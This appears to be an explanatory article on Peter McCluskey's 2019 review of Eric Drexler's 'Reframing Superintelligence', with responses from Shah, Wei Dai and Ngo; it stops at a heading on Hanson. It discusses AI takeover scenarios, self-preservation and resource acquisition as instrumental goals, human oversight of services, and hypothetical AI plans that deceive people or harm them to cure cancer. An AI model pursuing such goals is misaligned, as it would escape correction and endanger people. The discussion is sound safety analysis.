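# Peter McCluskey's "Drexler on AI Risk": a 2019 review of comprehensive AI services

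## The unified-agent picture and Drexler's services model, up to January 2019

*Drexler on AI Risk* (2019) is a review essay by Peter McCluskey about the form that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might take. McCluskey, a stock market speculator long involved in transhumanist circles, published it on 30 January 2019 on the blog Bayesian Investor, and it also appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong. It reviews Eric Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford issued the same month. Drexler was by then best known for his work on atomically precise manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology. According to the EA Forum page *Eric Drexler*, he presented the idea to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and to graduate students in *Nanosystems* (1992), and later turned to AI risk.

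The report is not an easy read. Drexler assembled it from documents he had circulated online between December 2016 and November 2018, and its forty sections overlap a good deal. McCluskey's essay is short. MIRI's *February 2019 Newsletter* linked to it as one of three discussions of the report, along with those by Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

### One agent that improves itself

Drexler was arguing against a picture that McCluskey attributes to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The picture centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In this picture, AGI takes the form of a unified agent, a single general-purpose AI that plans and acts towards its own goals. McCluskey calls this "agent AGI".

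The usual way to describe such an agent's goals is a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent chooses the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(*o*|*a*) × U(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, where P(*o*|*a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is the outcome's utility. As Drexler recalls, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose choices satisfy a few reasonable conditions must choose as if it were maximising such a sum for some utility function.

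The theorem doesn't specify what the function is about. The function may encode a narrow goal, which concerns only a specific output, such as the next translated sentence, or a broad goal, which concerns large parts of the world over a long time. The unified agent of the older picture has a broad goal, and much of the danger comes from that. Staying in operation, becoming smarter and acquiring resources all help with almost any broad goal, so an agent could have reason to pursue them whatever its final aim. Bostrom calls these intermediate aims convergent instrumental goals.

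The picture also requires an explanation of how one machine could outclass everyone else. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, and predicted an "intelligence explosion". According to Drexler, later writers placed this whole loop inside a single AI that repeatedly redesigns itself to become more capable, a process called recursive self-improvement. In this account, the AI first becomes good at AI development and applies that skill to itself. It then gains general superhuman competence, including the ability to model the world and carry out a workable plan for seizing control. The transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it is called takeoff. If takeoff is fast enough, the first system through it has no rival of comparable ability and can take over the world. Drexler caricatured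 the result in a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*: "The AI" gets to decide the future of the universe, so it had better understand what people want.

Drexler finds that people give two reasons why anyone would build a unified agent. One is that self-improving AI produces such agents almost unavoidably. The other is that they would be so uniquely valuable that developers could not resist building them. He intends his own model to undercut both.

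### General intelligence from many services

Drexler's model is called comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He uses "service" to mean a task that an AI system performs, using bounded time and resources, for a person or another program.

Drexler's argument begins with the work of AI developers. Research and development is a collection of loosely connected tasks, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network architectures, designing chips, testing products, and dealing with customers. Drexler notes that none of them requires competence at everything. Since people do these tasks, anyone who grants that AI will eventually automate all human tasks must also grant that it will automate these. Some of this automation had started by 2017, when researchers were using reinforcement learning (training by reward signals) to find network designs and better procedures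 for training networks. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected that dependence on human insight to last for some time.

In Drexler's model, AI development can improve recursively without any single system rewriting itself. Each task that developers automate speeds up the remaining research, some of which produces better tools for automating the next task. This feedback loop runs through the whole field, and Drexler puts no obvious limit on its speed.

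The range of services also grows. Building a new service consists of smaller tasks, such as interpreting a request, proposing an implementation, writing and testing it, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. Once services exist for all of these tasks, the collection becomes general, because it can extend itself to whatever task a client brings. Drexler told his audience in 2018 that the C in CAIS, for "comprehensive", plays the same role as the G in AGI, for "general". An obvious objection is that this leads to a regress, since something has to build the services that build other services. Drexler calls the regress "loopy, not infinite" in the report, because service developers are themselves service providers whose service is development.

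Drexler's services model depends heavily on separating learning from doing. A person learns and works with the same brain, but a released AI program can be fixed software that learns nothing while it runs. In Drexler's example of self-driving cars, the manufacturer pools the experience of a whole fleet, trains better driving software centrally, tests it and sends it out as an update, so every car improves without modifying itself. He presents this as an extension of ordinary modularity, the practice of building a system from separate parts with defined tasks and interfaces.

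Drexler's model still includes agents, such as a self-driving car, which plans and acts but has a bounded job. Progress in the model does not depend on a unified agent, however. Somebody with access to advanced services could still build one, and Drexler thinks it likely that somebody will "unless actively prevented". He explicitly offers the model both as a description of where AI development is heading and as advice to keep it heading there. The deduction from tasks to automated research only partly supports the description. It shows that developers can reach general capability without a unified agent, if AI can automate every human task at all, but not that they will keep developing AI that way.

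Machine translation is the strongest example because it shows that a system can have broad knowledge and a narrow task. A translation program only has to turn one string of text into another, and its task ends with each piece of text. Yet a better translator would have more knowledge of nearly everything its texts discuss, including chemistry, history, sport and human motives. The systems of the time already showed traces of this. Drexler describes a Google model that handled twelve language pairs with no more parameters than a model for one pair. In this model, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had similar internal representations, so the network had learned something close to meaning in general. McCluskey writes that a goal confined to the next unit of text sets no obvious limit on how sophisticated the system's model of the world can be.

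So great knowledge does not by itself give a system a broad goal. Drexler calls it an open question how many other tasks resemble translation in this respect. He adds that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it for unconstrained profit-seeking. McCluskey is unsure exactly where the line between narrow and broad goals falls once a program has a memory.

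### Why many rational agents need not add up to one

A defender of the unified-agent picture could reply that even if every service is narrow, a large enough collection of clever services might together behave like a single agent with a single goal. Drexler reports that people in AI safety discussions widely assumed this, and he responds to it in section 6.7 of his report.

He grants for the sake of argument that each service is a rational agent with its own utility function. Even then, there is no standard way to combine these functions into one. If one service scores outcomes by accuracy and another by speed, the two scales have no common unit, so any sum depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. Rational agents also don't reliably serve their joint interest. For example, if two sellers each earn more by advertising whatever the other does, both will advertise. Each has maximised its own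 utility, but their efforts cancel out and both end up poorer than if neither had advertised. Because both could have done better, the outcome is not Pareto optimal. A single agent whose utility rose whenever both sellers gained would not have picked it.

In a system of services this friction can be useful. A client may want one service to propose designs and a rival service to find fault with them. The client can also consult either one without the other. Drexler considers this point more fundamental, because treating the services as a single entity ignores the client's ability to choose between them. Some services cannot conspire at all, because a fixed function from input to output cannot negotiate or adjust its behaviour to suit another system's purpose.

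The argument shows that the system need not maximise a utility function, which is much weaker than showing that it never will. Part of the weakness is logical. Drexler observes a few paragraphs earlier that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions can be trivial to satisfy. An agent indifferent between all outcomes meets them whatever it does, so by that standard some utility function fits any system. The substantive claim is that the system need not maximise a function that amounts to a coherent plan for the world.

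The sellers' example also depends on how the agents reason. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Drexler on AI Risk*, one reader asked whether the Pareto claim still holds if the agents follow functional decision theory. Such agents choose as if they were deciding for every sufficiently similar reasoner, so two near-identical sellers would both hold back. To guard against this, Drexler wants many services with different training, different information and opposed tasks, most of them working on single problems without memory of earlier ones. This protection depends on engineers choosing to build the services that way.

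Drexler acknowledges that developers could deliberately combine services into a unified agent, and that agent-like behaviour could also emerge without anybody intending it, much as evolution produced powerful agents from simpler ancestors. He expects unwanted interactions between services to be routine and calls for research into the conditions under which they become dangerous. In section 6.7, he rejects only the presumption that a system of capable services must collapse into a unified agent.

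### The nanotechnology parallel

McCluskey noticed that Drexler had made a similar move before. Drexler's early descriptions of nanotechnology involved machines that copy themselves, which led to fears of "grey goo", a scenario that Open Philanthropy describes as tiny self-replicating machines consuming the Earth's resources. Drexler then recommended nanofactories instead. In that scheme no single machine can copy itself, but people can still use the products of nanotechnology to build better nanofactories, so the technology as a whole keeps improving.

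McCluskey reads CAIS as removing the "self" from recursive self-improvement, just as nanofactories removed it from self-replication. In both cases a more decentralised process replaces the single machine and preserves more of existing practice, whether ordinary factories or ordinary AI development. Ngo had drawn the same parallel in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* on 12 January 2019.

The comparison makes the structure of the proposal easy to grasp. McCluskey does not count it in Drexler's favour, as a sign that he has seen this kind of problem before, or against him, as a sign that he is reusing an old answer. The history suggests that nanotechnology shaped Drexler's views, but Yudkowsky's view seems to McCluskey to follow a pattern from science fiction, in which one man saves or perhaps destroys the world, and one could tell similar stories about mainstream AI researchers. This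 indicates little about who is right. If anything, it is a reason to distrust everyone somewhat, since it suggests that considerations of only marginal relevance are influencing them all.

### What Drexler concedes, and what CAIS is for

The two camps have some common ground. McCluskey opens the review with three claims that Drexler does not dispute: an intelligence explosion might come somewhat suddenly and in the fairly near future, it is hard to align an AI's values reliably with human values, and recursive self-improvement of the kind Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine would be seriously dangerous. McCluskey suspects that Drexler would disagree with some of the details, and finds him more cautious than most writers about predictions on all three.

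The report mostly supports this. Drexler warns that even extreme risks could arise sooner than people expect, and that self-modifying agents could threaten human existence if nobody directs or constrains them properly. The agreement is weaker on values. Asked in 2018 whether the alignment problem survives in his framework, Drexler replied that he was not quite sure what the term meant there, and that it probably meant something much narrower. He hopes nobody will have to give one powerful agent the right values before much better help is available, and he does not say that doing so would be easy.

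That hope fits the modest purpose McCluskey ascribes to CAIS. He describes it as an attempt to make it less likely that the first AGI to pass some threshold conquers the world, not as a full solution to AI risk. It is also meant to preserve, somewhat beyond human-level AI, the corrigibility of present systems, meaning their disposition to let people correct, change or shut them down. It should also put off the need for a permanent solution until there is more intelligence to apply to the problem. Drexler makes a similar concession in one of his headings, that CAIS can "mitigate" but not "solve" the problem of controlling AGI.

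## McCluskey's review of January 2019: services weighed against a unified agent

How much CAIS can reduce AI risk depends on whether services stay narrow and whether they can compete with a unified agent. Most of *Drexler on AI Risk* is about these two questions, and McCluskey leaves both partly open.

### Narrow and broad goals

The case for services only helps if developers can tell a narrow goal from a broad one. McCluskey gives an easy example of each. Software that waits for a command, produces a result and returns to its previous state has a narrow goal, because it gains nothing from events after it answers. A general-purpose agent whose designers want it to maximise a company's stock price has a broad goal. Almost anything in the economy can move a share price, so the agent has reasons to interfere nearly everywhere. Drexler imagines a more dangerous system, with full access to the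 internet and the objective of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in share prices and then crash a power grid.

A narrow goal needs limits on time and resources as well as on subject matter. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointing out to him around 1990 that a machine could pursue the goal of playing the best possible game of chess by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. Drexler thinks practical tasks come with limits on time and resources, because clients want results without undue cost or delay.

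Unlike a program that resets after each job, one that remembers a customer could, in principle, act today to get a better result next month. McCluskey is unsure how to classify the voice assistants Siri and Alexa, whose designers have some incentive to give them long-term goals so that they learn each customer's desires better. He can imagine this fitting CAIS, but he can also imagine it making them behave much like agents.

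Drexler's separation of learning from doing is a partial remedy. Digital systems keep memory in a distinct physical place, so engineers can control what a service retains, restart it from a saved state, and remove memory from services that don't need it. This doesn't help them classify a service that is useful because it remembers.

Drexler writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents. He wants engineers to study how to build stable and transparent systems, and other researchers to study which systems might unintentionally start to behave like agents. McCluskey is more optimistic. He grants that a bright line may be impossible to explain to laypeople, but he has a "strong intuition" that machine learning developers could explain it to each other well enough to agree on the cases that matter.

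McCluskey and Drexler disagree less than they seem to, since people can agree about most cases even when the boundary is blurred. They also have different boundaries in mind. McCluskey is classifying the goals of individual programs, while Drexler is also worried about dangerous systems made of harmless parts, which developers could miss even if they agreed about every part. The distinction holds for the clear cases, which is enough for much of Drexler's argument. For the hard cases McCluskey has only his intuition, and he admits that he is dissatisfied with the available descriptions of the distinction. Judging by the voice assistants, commercial pressure will push products towards these hard cases.

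### Speed and power

McCluskey says that CAIS would "maybe" develop more slowly than recursive self-improvement, since nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement would be. He is also unsure whether human oversight is compatible with rapid development, partly because he doesn't know what to compare it with. An agent that needed no human feedback might well develop faster than a system of services checked by people, but it would lose much of that advantage if it often had to stop and ask for approval.

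Drexler addresses oversight in section 24 by separating three human roles in research. Participants work inside the development loop and can slow it down. Other people guide the research by setting objectives and assessing results, or monitor it by watching for danger and intervening. He argues that people can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so these roles need not slow it.

This works reasonably well for basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the world until somebody builds a product from it. Drexler expects many products to need extensive human involvement, and he places them outside the scope of that section. Even in basic research, a monitor who sees trouble must interrupt the loop quickly enough to matter. Drexler gives good reason to think that people need not slow the discovery of better AI techniques, but he doesn't show that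 services would reach users as fast as an unchecked agent could act.

On power, McCluskey attributes part of the disagreement to how far people expect currently understood techniques to produce human-level AI. He wonders whether another part comes from comparing a unified agent to very driven businessmen, such as Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and AI services to bureaucracies whose employees show less initiative, such as the post office and the cable company Comcast. He is tempted to conclude that a unified agent would be more visionary and more eager to improve, but he distrusts this reasoning because it treats intelligence as if it were human. The only support he can offer for it is that the patterns look relevant.

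Drexler draws the opposite lesson from organisations, pointing out that today's superhuman abilities belong to those in which specialists divide the work. Musk and Gates themselves got their results through large companies. If the same evidence supports either side, it probably deserves little weight.

McCluskey then questions Drexler's extrapolation from standard software practice for a similar reason. If the analogy with people doesn't help, the situation is new enough that this extrapolation may not help either, though he has no great confidence in any alternative. Drexler has one argument that relies less on extrapolation. An agent that improves itself must still do the tasks of AI research, and doing them inside a single agent doesn't make them simpler. This weakens the idea that self-improvement is a short cut, but tight integration might still save the time that separate services spend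 on coordination, so McCluskey is right not to settle the question.

### Modular systems and opaque parts

Modularity normally makes software easier to develop, which favours CAIS. It seems less important in machine learning, where, as McCluskey notes, a typical system relearns a good deal that it could have delegated to another component. But he expects developers to combine machine learning with other techniques, and modularity should be valuable in those combinations even if the learned parts are not modular. Drexler lists many of them in section 37. In Go programs, for example, a conventional search explores possible moves while a neural network guides which ones it explores.

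McCluskey also repeats a remark by Google researchers, which Drexler quotes, that machine learning code makes up only a small fraction of a real machine learning system. This doesn't show that the intelligence itself is divided among parts, as CAIS requires. The remark would also be true of one enormous, undivided network that a company had surrounded with data pipelines and monitoring tools.

Better evidence comes from a 2017 translation system that Drexler describes. A managing component sends sentence fragments to a few small "expert" networks selected from thousands. The experts share an architecture, but during training they came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning. Division of labour evidently helps even inside a learned system. However, no engineer defined the experts' tasks, and Drexler calls the specialisms "peculiar". Modularity is attractive for safety largely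 because people can test or replace parts one by one, which would be hard to do with these experts.

McCluskey proposed testing some of this by counting the independently trained modules in self-driving cars. He suspected that research papers make machine learning look more monolithic than it is, because undivided systems are easier to understand and most papers present a single new feature. He also wondered whether people underestimate CAIS, as they do markets, because decentralised systems are hard to model. He had little confidence in that guess, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't seem especially prone to underestimate markets.

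MIRI worries about neural networks because the safety of a large, opaque system is hard to judge. McCluskey suspects that complex models of the world are inherently hard to analyse, so he would be rather pessimistic if safety required the transparency MIRI hopes for. Drexler's approach requires less transparency, because components can stay opaque if they communicate through readable protocols and each has a goal narrow enough to limit the risk from its hidden workings.

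In one of Drexler's examples, an AI system that organises food production would normally call on services for preparing and delivering food. If it called on a service for synthesising neurotoxins, an observer could raise the alarm without understanding the inside of either system.

This depends on designers valuing readable protocols. Such protocols help human developers work faster, but McCluskey fears that having AI generate systems with less readable ones will be faster still. Even if the protocols are unreadable, Drexler argues, a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have. That limits a vision system with no information about finance much more than a translator with some information about nearly everything. The argument for opaque parts holds as long as people design the connections or insist on being able to read them, but competition could make both hard to sustain.

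### The cancer example

McCluskey says that if an AI is told to cure cancer and does so without further human interaction, it might misjudge what people would approve of. It might, for instance, choose to upload patients' minds to computers or freeze their bodies to preserve them. Drexler takes his version of the example from a paper by Nate Soares of MIRI, in which the possible failures include stealing resources and kidnapping people for experiments.

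Under CAIS, people, with substantial help from AI, would split the goal into narrower ones. They would check that each is compatible with human welfare and reject any that are too hard to evaluate. Drexler argues that biomedical research is already organized this way. Developing a single treatment takes many separate skills, and laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight of investments, experiments on living subjects and clinical use.

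McCluskey guesses that the checks would delay a cure by hours to months compared with an agent. An example with invented numbers shows how the range can be so wide. Suppose the project has 200 subtasks and each check takes four working hours.

- If every subtask must wait for approval of the one before, the delay is 200 × 4 = 800 hours, or twenty 40-hour weeks.
- If the subtasks are independent and twenty teams check them at the same time, the delay is 800 ÷ 20 = 40 hours, or one week.
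- If research continues during the checks and only the last three approvals hold anything up, the delay is 3 × 4 = 12 hours.

People do the same amount of checking each time, but the work waits for different numbers of checks.

McCluskey expects most people to accept such a delay as reasonable in exchange for lower risk. That seems right, especially since an agent that obeyed the law would also have to wait for regulators and clinical trials. Still, a delay of months would mean more deaths, and he finds the example "close enough to be unsettling". He could not think of a realistic case in which delay would create a strong incentive to use a unified agent.

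One reader of the review gave the example of high-speed stock trading. Drexler had already conceded that speed will favour direct AI control in financial trading and missile defence. He argues that long-term strategy is different because people have time to choose among the options an AI suggests. Cancer research is also one of the slower tasks. A trading program that maximises profit over long periods is harder to classify, and Drexler says money-maximising agents present "particularly difficult problems".

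With Wei Dai's objections to CAIS in mind, McCluskey concludes that in some cases the approach probably depends quite heavily on human judgement about which tasks to give a service. He thinks it depends much less on the system's own estimates of human approval, provided that experts can tell how reliable the estimates are, and that they can and will limit who uses the more dangerous high-level services.

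His second conclusion is harder to defend when speed matters. Drexler suggests using predictive models of human concerns to direct people's limited attention. If such a model clears 180 subtasks in the illustration and refers only 20 to people, the checks take 80 hours instead of 800, even when done one after another. But nobody has examined the other 180, so their safety depends on the model's estimates. Drexler warns that criteria for approval may be intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

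A plan can also be unacceptable even when each of its parts is acceptable, so somebody has to judge the whole. Drexler would have rival AI systems criticise the plan. McCluskey expects researchers to find a safe way to use CAIS, but says that it isn't close to "idiot-proof" without significant trial and error. Trial and error is tolerable only if the early errors are small. Drexler expects them to be, because he thinks large failures rarely come before smaller ones.

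### Who gets there first

Nanotechnology developers had a clear reason to prefer nanofactories, which were safer and had few downsides. AI developers' incentives are less clear because it is harder to tell whether unified agents would have advantages. Much therefore depends on relatively responsible organisations developing CAIS well before anyone else can build equally powerful AI. McCluskey finds this plausible but calls it one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

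He reads Drexler as expecting the first human-level AI to come from an organisation like Google or OpenAI. Developers there would probably be satisfied with the progress CAIS offers, so even moderate concern about risk would deter them from building an agent. A poorly funded startup or a lone hacker might be more tempted to take that risk.

Expensive hardware would keep such outsiders away, but section 40 of the report gives a reason to doubt that the hardware will be expensive. McCluskey summarises it as suggesting that existing supercomputers have about human-level raw computing power. Drexler's claim is more worrying, because he argues that a machine performing one petaflop per second (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second) probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw computing power, and in 2017 a laboratory could buy one for about $150,000. The manufacturer marketed it as a "deep-learning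 supercomputer", which may explain McCluskey's wording, but the large supercomputer Drexler mentions for comparison was about a hundred times faster.

Drexler reaches this result by comparing the share of the machine that an AI task uses at roughly human speed with the share of the brain's activity that he thinks an equivalent task would need. Dividing the brain's share by the machine's share gives *R*, the machine's capacity relative to the brain's.

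| Task | Operations per second | Share of machine | Assumed share of brain | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 100 |
| Transcribing speech in real time | 10⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 1,000 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10¹¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 100 |

The brain shares are rough judgements, as Drexler says, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. For images, *R* falls below 1 only if the task needs less than one hundred-thousandth of the brain. A more serious doubt is that these narrow tasks may not represent what the rest of the brain does. Drexler notes that estimates based on simulating neurons give values of *R* from 1 down to one ten-millionth, depending on the level of detail.

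Affordable hardware that can run an AI may be too small to develop one. By Drexler's figures, training a translation system took about 10²¹ operations, which would take the $150,000 machine nearly twelve days. Training broader abilities could take far more, and he expects access to large-scale computing to be critical for competitive AI development. But he also expects the capacity for AI research to spread widely. His report therefore gives some support both to McCluskey's hope that large institutions will arrive first and to the fear that they won't. McCluskey adds that human-level AI may need too many different components for a small organisation to handle, but he doesn't like relying on that.

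An outsider might also assemble an agent from services that others provide. McCluskey thinks combining a self-driving car, Google Translate, an aircraft designer and a theorem prover would not be dangerous. A combination that included a strategic planning service might be, because that service could generate plans with dangerously broad goals. He cites section 27.7 for the prediction that senior decision makers would have access to such a service, and says they would probably restrict access to it.

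Section 27.7 supports less than that. Drexler predicts there that senior decision makers will keep their authority and not hand it to AI systems, but he says nothing about keeping planning services from other people. That restriction is McCluskey's addition, and it may be hard to enforce, since a collection of services that can build any new service could also build a planner. The incentives argument is incomplete because it depends on responsible developers arriving first and then controlling access, and McCluskey doesn't explain how they would control it.

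### The advice and the 50% estimate

McCluskey recommends a consortium of AI companies that would promote safety guidelines and spread a consensus on how to keep tasks narrow rather than broad. Drexler had proposed guidelines that start from existing good practice, such as bounded tasks, testing before release and modular design, and so place little burden on researchers. McCluskey also credits CAIS with reducing the pressure to classify ordinary AI research as dangerous, which gives researchers less reason to resist safety work.

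A consortium would have little control over the startup or hacker who worries McCluskey most. He also proposes a "fire alarm" that would sound if developers had to adopt broad goals to compete. Both the consortium and the alarm would need a workable definition of a broad goal.

McCluskey also advises AI safety researchers not to write as if they knew whether recursive self-improvement is stronger than the alternatives. Describing it as much more powerful may tempt developers to try it, while dismissing it may make people complacent. This advice follows from the uncertainty about speed and power, and it applies to Drexler as well as to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Drexler titles one section "AGI agents offer no compelling value", which is a stronger claim than his arguments support.

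McCluskey is cautiously favourable towards CAIS. He finds it somewhat better grounded in existing software practice than the picture in *Superintelligence*, and he thinks it gives more reason for hope. Developers can attempt it with little extra work or risk because it resembles standard practice. He also wants somebody to turn Drexler's report into something more rigorous.

He ends by saying he is "around 50%" confident that CAIS, together with normal vigilance from developers, would be "sufficient" to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. This figure is conditional on developers following CAIS and exercising normal vigilance. If *c* is the probability that they do, and *q* is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if they don't, the overall chance is 0.5*c* + *q*(1 − *c*). McCluskey gives neither number. If *c* were 0.7, for example, the total would be 0.41 if the alternative were a reckless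 race to build agents with *q* at 0.2, and 0.59 if it were CAIS with exceptional vigilance and *q* at 0.8.

His wording leaves unclear whether "CAIS" means that everyone keeps to services or only that the leading developers do. The 50% excludes the danger from an outsider who builds an agent under the first reading but includes it under the second, which fits the word "sufficient" better.

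## How the review compares with other responses of 2019

Several other readers of Drexler's report were more definite than McCluskey about whether services could keep up with a unified agent. Pablo and Leo's (2020) EA Forum bibliography lists five writers who responded in 2019: Rohin Shah, Richard Ngo, McCluskey, Robin Hanson and Scott Alexander. McCluskey's response was the third. He answers only one critic of CAIS by name, Wei Dai, who had commented on Shah's post.

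### Shah on modular and integrated systems

Shah, an AI safety researcher, posted a summary of Drexler's report on LessWrong on 8 January and added two dissenting opinions. He questioned whether modular systems would last. Machine learning researchers had repeatedly found that end-to-end training, in which one system learns the whole path from raw input to final output, beats a design that engineers divide into stages. This had happened in computer vision and language processing, and Shah thought robotics was going the same way. He expected services to arrive first, because structured methods need less computing power, but he expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one.

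Drexler replied to Shah by email that agents only look simpler and more efficient because an opaque box hides their mechanism. The exchange led Shah to separate two questions. One is whether future systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and integrated. The other is whether an opaque, integrated system would have the long-term goals that make a unified agent dangerous. Shah still disagreed with Drexler about modularity, but thought it reasonable to expect even integrated systems to specialise in bounded tasks. He would still worry about inner optimisers, learned processes inside a network that pursue their own aims.

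McCluskey's position seems stronger when modularity and narrow goals are treated as separate questions. He doubts that modularity matters as much in machine learning as elsewhere, but he also observes in *Drexler on AI Risk* that developers were "fairly strongly sticking" to narrow goals for each learned component. Developers could keep goals narrow even if they stopped building modular systems. A single enormous translation network, for example, isn't modular but still only translates. Counting the modules in self-driving cars, as McCluskey proposed, would therefore provide little evidence about goals.

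A commenter called jvmncs noted that systems could fall between the extremes. A language service might supply a translator, a keyboard corrector and several text classifiers, and learn from the errors of all of them. Shah broadly agreed, but expected the shared representation to become harder for people to read as the services became more integrated. This is a problem for McCluskey, because he accepts opaque parts on the condition that people can read the connections between them.

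Shah also disagrees with Drexler's separation of learning from doing, because a released system may keep learning or may use an external memory to make plans that nobody trained it to make. In a comment on the same page, McCluskey had tried to define narrow goals. He wrote that a deployed network has goals that concern only "a specific set of numbers that it outputs", and that a network still in training is only slightly harder to analyse. When a reader asked what he meant by a bounded utility function, he explained that he meant bounds on which parts of spacetime the function covers. These explanations are clearer than anything in the review, but they work best for fixed programs. Shah is worried about programs with memory, which McCluskey admits are hard to classify.

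Shah suggested that a narrow program might never learn to break out of its limits, because its first clumsy attempts would fail and training would discourage them before it had enough practice to become competent. Donald Hobson replied that an AI confined to such gradual learning would be so limited that people would still have large incentives to build something more general. Shah agreed that this was the crux for many people and was quite unsure about it himself.

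### Wei Dai's objections and McCluskey's answer

Dai had read a draft of the report and thought Drexler gave too little space to "human safety problems", the ways people's judgement can fail and AI can make the failures worse. Shah suggested services that would warn people about disruptive technologies or their own blind spots. Dai doubted machine learning could produce them, since history offers few examples to learn from. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but it could also replace many narrow services, so the world would already have moved past CAIS.

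Dai also objected to the timing in section 32 of the report. There, Drexler describes a period of "unopposed preparation", in which responsible people use very capable services to build defences before anyone has a unified agent. Dai asked why there would be such a period, since somebody could put together an agent from existing services, or hire services to design one, as soon as the services were good enough.

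Shah guessed that Drexler would see little danger in this, because the agent would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that nobody would then need special defences against the agent, yet section 32 is about such defences. Dai thought Drexler might expect agents to need conceptual breakthroughs that services do not. Shah offered some support for this, saying that existing training methods produce systems that optimise over limited periods and that it was unclear how to use them for longer ones. But Dai saw no reason why that breakthrough should come later than the others CAIS requires, and Shah conceded that Drexler's arguments weren't strong enough to convince everyone.

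In Dai's version of the cancer example, a user asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service has a bounded job, which ends when it has written the plan, but the plan may involve deceiving anyone who would interfere, or even human extinction. Somebody in a hurry to build an agent then removes human review of the plan and has a machine carry it out directly. Shah accepted that the dangerous subgoals had moved "one level up", from the service into the plan. He hoped they would be easier to find there, though he couldn't really say why.

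In his first reply in the thread, McCluskey said that "cure cancer" is too broad a goal for Drexler to consider safe, and that CAIS requires some "not-yet-common sense" about what goals to give software. Shah thought a plan maker did qualify as a service. After rereading section 27, McCluskey added that senior decision makers would probably restrict access to planning services, an argument he repeats in the review.

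This answer works for careful users. Dai's user is removing safeguards on purpose, so advice about narrower goals doesn't help, and only restricting access remains. Dai had already said in the same discussion that access to lower-level services would be hard to limit, and that services that improve safety might arrive late. McCluskey comes close to conceding the point about timing when he calls the head start of responsible organisations one of the weakest parts of Drexler's analysis.

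McCluskey also attributes some of Dai's objections to a disagreement about whether unified agents have benefits. This is only partly right, because a person who hopes to seize power before the defences are ready has a motive, which ordinary customers lack, for building such an agent. If CAIS depends "quite heavily" on human judgement in some cases, as McCluskey concludes, Dai's worry about the quality of that judgement becomes more pressing, but McCluskey doesn't pursue it.

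### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, published on 12 January, Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the first half of Drexler's story. He expects services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For instance, a program might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. He has doubts about what comes after, because he thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

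Many tasks are hard to divide cleanly among weak services. While writing his critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. It came from conversations, essays and broad background knowledge, and it kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another to do the writing.

A general AI might still have parts, but Ngo expects training to find better parts than engineers can specify, because nobody knows how the best cognitive structures work. Drexler requires each service to perform a known task. Without that requirement, Ngo says, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways. Many services would also need similar abilities, so it would probably be more efficient to merge them into one system that learns new tasks as quickly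 as people do.

Strong services raise a different problem, because something has to combine them for each new task. Ngo imagines an "overseer" service that has broad knowledge and superhuman planning ability, and runs long enough to carry out and monitor complex plans. If the overseer has goals of its own, it can use every other service to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would also build the overseer from bounded services, but that again raises the question of whether a system divided this way can compete.

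Companies would meanwhile remove people from decision-making to become more efficient. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, a company has no reason to keep the chief executive. Its separate AIs may then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

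McCluskey is more hopeful about modularity because he expects developers to combine machine learning with ordinary software. That doesn't fully answer Ngo, who objects only to modules whose roles people must specify or understand. In the cancer example, McCluskey assumes that people can divide the work and asks how long the checks will take. If dividing the work loses something, as Ngo's essay suggests, the result will be worse as well as later. Restricting access doesn't solve the overseer problem either, because it only limits who may give the overseer orders, and Ngo is worried about how the overseer carries them out.

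McCluskey is more careful than Ngo about comparing AI with humans. Ngo infers that AGI will probably resemble people, the only known general intelligences, in being individuals with open-ended goals. McCluskey was tempted by such comparisons but distrusted them. Ngo's argument is stronger when it relies on the record of end-to-end training, which is evidence about machines rather than people.

Ngo also argues, with less confidence, that technical researchers should concentrate on unified agents even if services come first. In his example, cutting a 50% risk from agents by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk from services by nine-tenths removes only 4.5. This assumes that agents are ten times as dangerous as services. But McCluskey's estimate leaves about a 50% chance that CAIS with normal vigilance won't be enough. If so, agents could be at most twice as dangerous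 as services, and cutting the risk from agents by 10% would achieve no more than cutting the risk from services by 20%. Anyone as worried about services as McCluskey therefore has much less reason to follow Ngo's advice.

### Hanson on the size of services

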